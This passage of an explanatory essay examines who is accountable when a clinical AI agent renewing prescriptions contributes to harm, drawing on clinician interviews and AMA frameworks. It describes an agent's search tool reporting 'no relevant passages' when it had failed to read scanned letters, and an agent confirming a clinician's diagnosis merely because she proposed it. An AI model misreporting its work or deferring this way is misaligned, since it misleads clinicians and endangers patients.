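Tracing requires someone who both understands the risk and knows that people will hold them responsible. Dr Koch knows she will be held responsible, but if nobody has told her that the agent skips scanned letters, she can't understand the risk she is taking. An engineer at the supplier might know about the scans but not expect to be held responsible, having no idea that clinics rely on the search. Neither of them would meet the tracing condition for the skipped letters.

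Software could renew prescriptions under meaningful human control without Dr Koch opening each file, if a signed protocol set a lower limit for blood pressure and she understood which patients it covered and how it could go wrong. Her approval does not provide that control, so on this account approving every case is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

The conditions help a clinic see where Matthias's gap would open, so that the clinic can change the workflow or decide not to use the agent, but they don't prove that the gap never opens. They leave a good deal to judgement. A hospital might claim that half an hour of training put everyone in a position to understand the system. People's reasons also differ. Dr Koch might care most about controlling a patient's blood pressure, while the patient cares more about singing without a cough.

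### What German doctors and nurses expected

Clinicians already expect to be held accountable for actions they didn't take. For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026.

Physicians and nurses both expected to remain responsible as AI systems did more on their own. Physicians talked more about answering for bad outcomes. One said, "So I can't really say, 'The AI did it, not me.'" Nurses talked more about having to notice an inappropriate action and step in. One pointed out that a patient harmed by an AI system would go to the nurses about it, not the system, and the nurses would have to deal with the problem even if they hadn't made the decision.

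Some of them feared this would make them lose control of their work, while others expected to become supervisors who handle exceptions and check results. A nurse worried that she could never feel finished for the day, because the system would still be running after she had done her own tasks. A rota could address part of that worry by naming someone else as accountable for the agent at night.

The participants wanted several things settled in advance:

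- which actions the system may take alone, which need approval and when a person must intervene
- a way to find out why the system is doing something, and what to do if they disagree
- a trail that lets them reconstruct its actions afterwards
- training in its limits as well as in how to use it
- a part in designing the workflow

Mache and colleagues call the mismatch between what a system does and who must answer for it an "accountability gap". They argue that clinicians can't reasonably take full responsibility for actions they can't adequately observe, understand, interrupt or reconstruct. They also want hospitals to separate responsibility for the AI system itself from responsibility for decisions about individual patients. Without that separation, Dr Koch could be held responsible for the hospital's choice of supplier every time she signed a prescription.

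The participants mostly described what they expected, since they didn't yet work with such agents. They had volunteered, some recruited through other participants, and had heard a standard description of agentic AI before the questions began. The study is therefore good evidence of what some clinicians worry about but offers little evidence of whom hospitals blame.

### The American Medical Association's four questions

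On 13 October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, published a framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. It isn't binding. In the National Law Review, Kallur and a co-author summarise the four questions that the AMA wants health care providers to ask:

1. What clinical function does the AI perform, for which patients and in what setting?
2. What shows that it can perform the function, and what happens if it fails?
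3. What may it do, and under what conditions?
4. Who is responsible for its risks and outcomes?

The worse the possible failure, the more rigorous the review of the evidence should be. Providers should also keep revisiting the second and third questions, because an agent's performance can change. For the renewal agent, a new model from the supplier would be a reason to revisit both.

Providers should assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks, and ability to prevent or reduce harm. This comes close to heeding Woods's warning, since someone with no real authority would be accountable for little. Several people could also be accountable for different parts of the same failure.

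If the rule held a hospital accountable only for the risks it knew about, the hospital could reduce its accountability by never testing its agent. The rule works better if "knowledge" includes whatever a careful hospital would have found out. The rule also doesn't weight its four factors, so people will disagree when one party had the authority and another had the knowledge.

The AMA has an interest in the answer, having already committed itself in its earlier AI principles to seeking limits on physicians' liability. Physicians usually control less of an AI system than its developer or the hospital does, so a rule that assigns accountability according to control will often favour them. The rule may still be right, but the AMA's interest is a reason to test it on a case where the physician behaves badly as well as one where she doesn't.

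### One harm, four parties

A 71-year-old woman has taken lisinopril for years. In April her cardiologist adds spironolactone, another drug that can raise potassium, and writes to her clinic asking for a potassium test in a week. The letter arrives as a scanned image. Nurses used to read every letter on arrival, but in February Dr Farah moved them to other work because the agent searches the letters before each renewal.

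Two weeks later the woman asks for more lisinopril. Her last potassium result is four months old and normal, so her request passes the clinic's rules. The agent's search tool can't read scans, but it returns "no relevant passages" instead of reporting this. Dr Koch sees a renewal with no problems listed and signs it after 34 seconds. Eleven days later the woman collapses with a dangerously high potassium level. She spends six days in hospital and recovers.

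| Party | What they knew or could have found out | What they could have done | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own tests showed that the search skipped scans | Made the tool report every page it couldn't read | A tool that reported a failed search as a clean one |
| Hospital | A third of its letters arrive as scans | Tried the agent on a sample of its own letters before installing it | Installing the agent without that test |
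| Workflow owner (Dr Farah) | Nobody had checked what the agent missed | Kept the nurses reading letters until someone had checked | Removing the only other step that could have caught the letter |
| Clinician (Dr Koch) | The screen showed no problems, and she didn't know about the scans | Opened the letters herself, if she had had the time | Signing without looking further, which is a small part of the failure |

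Under the AMA's rule, Dr Koch had the authority to refuse the renewal, but she knew little about the risk and could do little in practice to prevent the harm. The developer knew the most and had the easiest remedy. Dr Farah had authority over the workflow and could have learned about the scans by asking Lind to compare 50 letters with the agent's results. The cardiologist might also have arranged the potassium test himself, though that would be true even if the clinic didn't use an agent.

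Small changes in the facts would change who is accountable. If the screen had warned "2 scanned letters not searched" and Dr Koch had signed anyway with time to spare, she would be mostly accountable. If the developer had warned the hospital in writing and the hospital had told nobody at the clinic, the hospital's share would grow and the developer's would shrink. If Dr Koch had complained for months about having 34 seconds for each renewal, whoever received those complaints would be more accountable.

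A contract could still leave a hospital paying for harm that a supplier's product caused if it includes an indemnification clause, which is a promise by one party to cover another's losses. On 29 October 2026 the AMA published a separate framework on liability. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and criticizes such clauses in suppliers' contracts.

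The woman shouldn't have to work any of this out. She knows Dr Koch, so Dr Koch might be the right person to ring her, explain what happened and stop the drugs from doing more harm. But making that call shouldn't count as Dr Koch admitting responsibility for the whole failure. Someone senior at the hospital should investigate the rest of it, which is presumably part of what the AMA means when it advises health systems to establish "executive accountability" for AI.

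### What a decision record must contain

The approval log from the earlier design would record that Dr Koch signed this exact order and when she signed it. On its own, it would be evidence against her and nobody else. A fair record also has to include what she could have known and what she could have done.

Gupta, in *Responsible AI in health care*, proposes a "trust passport" that could include some of this. Pradeep Gupta, a partner at the consulting firm Deloitte India, would record the version of the model and its permitted uses, and whether someone accepted, changed or rejected its output, who did so and on what grounds. His article is an opinion piece, and he doesn't report a trial of the idea. For the woman's renewal, a fuller record might look like this:

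| What to record | Entry | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Renewed lisinopril, same dose, 90 days; signed by Dr Koch | Which decision was hers |
| The agent and its role | Model version; role table approved by Dr Farah in February | Who set the limits she worked within |
| What she saw | A copy of the screen, including "no relevant passages" | Whether she had any warning |
| What the agent didn't read or pass on | Two scanned letters | Where the failure began |
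| What she did with the draft | Accepted without changes | Whether she departed from the agent's proposal |
| Her reason | "Pressure controlled, potassium normal" | What she was relying on |
| Time and workload | 34 seconds; 95 items to approve in 90 minutes | Whether she could have looked further |
| Her power to refuse | One click, no explanation required | Whether her authority was real |
| What happened next | High potassium 11 days later; investigation opened | Whether anyone corrected the problem |

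The workload entry is easy to leave out and probably the most important for fairness. Without it, "34 seconds" suggests a careless doctor, because readers can't see that the clinic had allowed her less than a minute for each item.

The list of unread letters would be more useful before the decision than after it. If software can record that the agent skipped two letters, it can also show Dr Koch a warning in time for her to open them.

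When a doctor and an agent both give an opinion, the record should show who gave theirs first and whether the other had access to it. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* warns that an agent asked to verify a clinician's tentative diagnosis may confirm it simply because the clinician proposed it. Someone who later read that both had diagnosed pneumonia might think they had reached that diagnosis independently, when the agent had only deferred to the clinician.

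Software can fill in most of these entries. If Dr Koch spent ten seconds typing a reason for each of her 95 items, she would lose almost 16 of her 90 minutes. The clinic could ask for a reason in one case out of ten, chosen at random before she decides, so that refusing never takes more typing than approving. She should be able to read the whole record, and neither she nor the hospital should be able to edit it.

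### If the agent is the better judge

So far, the person named as accountable has usually been the one who makes the decision. This is harder to defend if an agent would decide better. A patient with a clot in her lung wants the right diagnosis far more than she wants a doctor who will answer for the wrong one. If MIRA's lead over board-certified physicians held in ordinary care, relying on the physicians would mean about 97 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Having someone to blame is a poor reason to accept those errors, so anyone who insists on a human decision has to explain what else those patients would gain.

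Some medical devices already make decisions on their own. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock without anyone's approval, because the patient could die before a doctor looked at the reading. People are still accountable for the shock. The cardiologist is responsible for choosing and programming the device, and the manufacturer is responsible for making sure it works.

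The best argument for keeping the decision with a person is about accountability, and it holds even if doctors are not more accurate. A doctor can answer for a diagnosis only if she understands it well enough to explain it and to notice if it was wrong. If she stops diagnosing patients, she may lose that ability within a few years, and the clinic would then have a name on the record but nobody who could explain the diagnosis or notice an error. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) makes a similar point, that physicians need independent expertise to oversee technology and remain accountable for it.

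There are other reasons for caution. A doctor can hear a patient's objection before deciding, while it can still change the outcome. Xu and colleagues found that the evidence of models' accuracy comes largely from benchmarks and controlled tests. A flaw in a model used by 500 hospitals can harm patients in all of them, whereas one doctor's bad habit affects only her own patients.

Who decides best is a separate question from who should be accountable. The first depends on evidence, and the answer could differ for each step and each group of patients. Accountability doesn't depend on accuracy, because an agent that is right 99% of the time still can't apologise, pay compensation or lose a licence when it is wrong. Gupta is right that superior analysis doesn't make a system accountable, but that doesn't mean the less accurate party should decide.

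A hospital could therefore let an agent make a particular diagnosis and hold a physician accountable for the range of cases it handles. She would need to see its results for different kinds of patients, and to be able to narrow the range or stop the agent without anyone's permission. She should also keep diagnosing some cases herself before seeing the agent's answer, so that she doesn't lose the skill. This loses some accuracy in those cases, unless she changes her mind when the agent is right. Choices that depend on what the patient values would stay with the patient and a clinician.

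The AMA's positions differ on whether this would be acceptable. The October framework's central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence", which seems to leave room for an agent to earn it. But in June 2026 the AMA had adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in March went further and sought model legislation against using AI in place of a physician to prescribe or manage care.

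Liability rules could also settle the matter for reasons that have little to do with patients. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA resolved on 9 November to seek laws protecting physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation. Under the same policy, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor would be liable if a defective product harmed a patient. The protection would help Dr Koch refuse a bad draft. It would also make ignoring an accurate agent legally safer than following it, because she could still face a claim if she followed a wrong recommendation from a product that wasn't defective.

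A physician might refuse to be accountable for an agent's diagnoses even after seeing good evidence that they are better than her own. Her refusal wouldn't show that the agent was unsafe, but it would leave the hospital with nobody to name as accountable, and some patients would get wrong diagnoses that the agent could have prevented.
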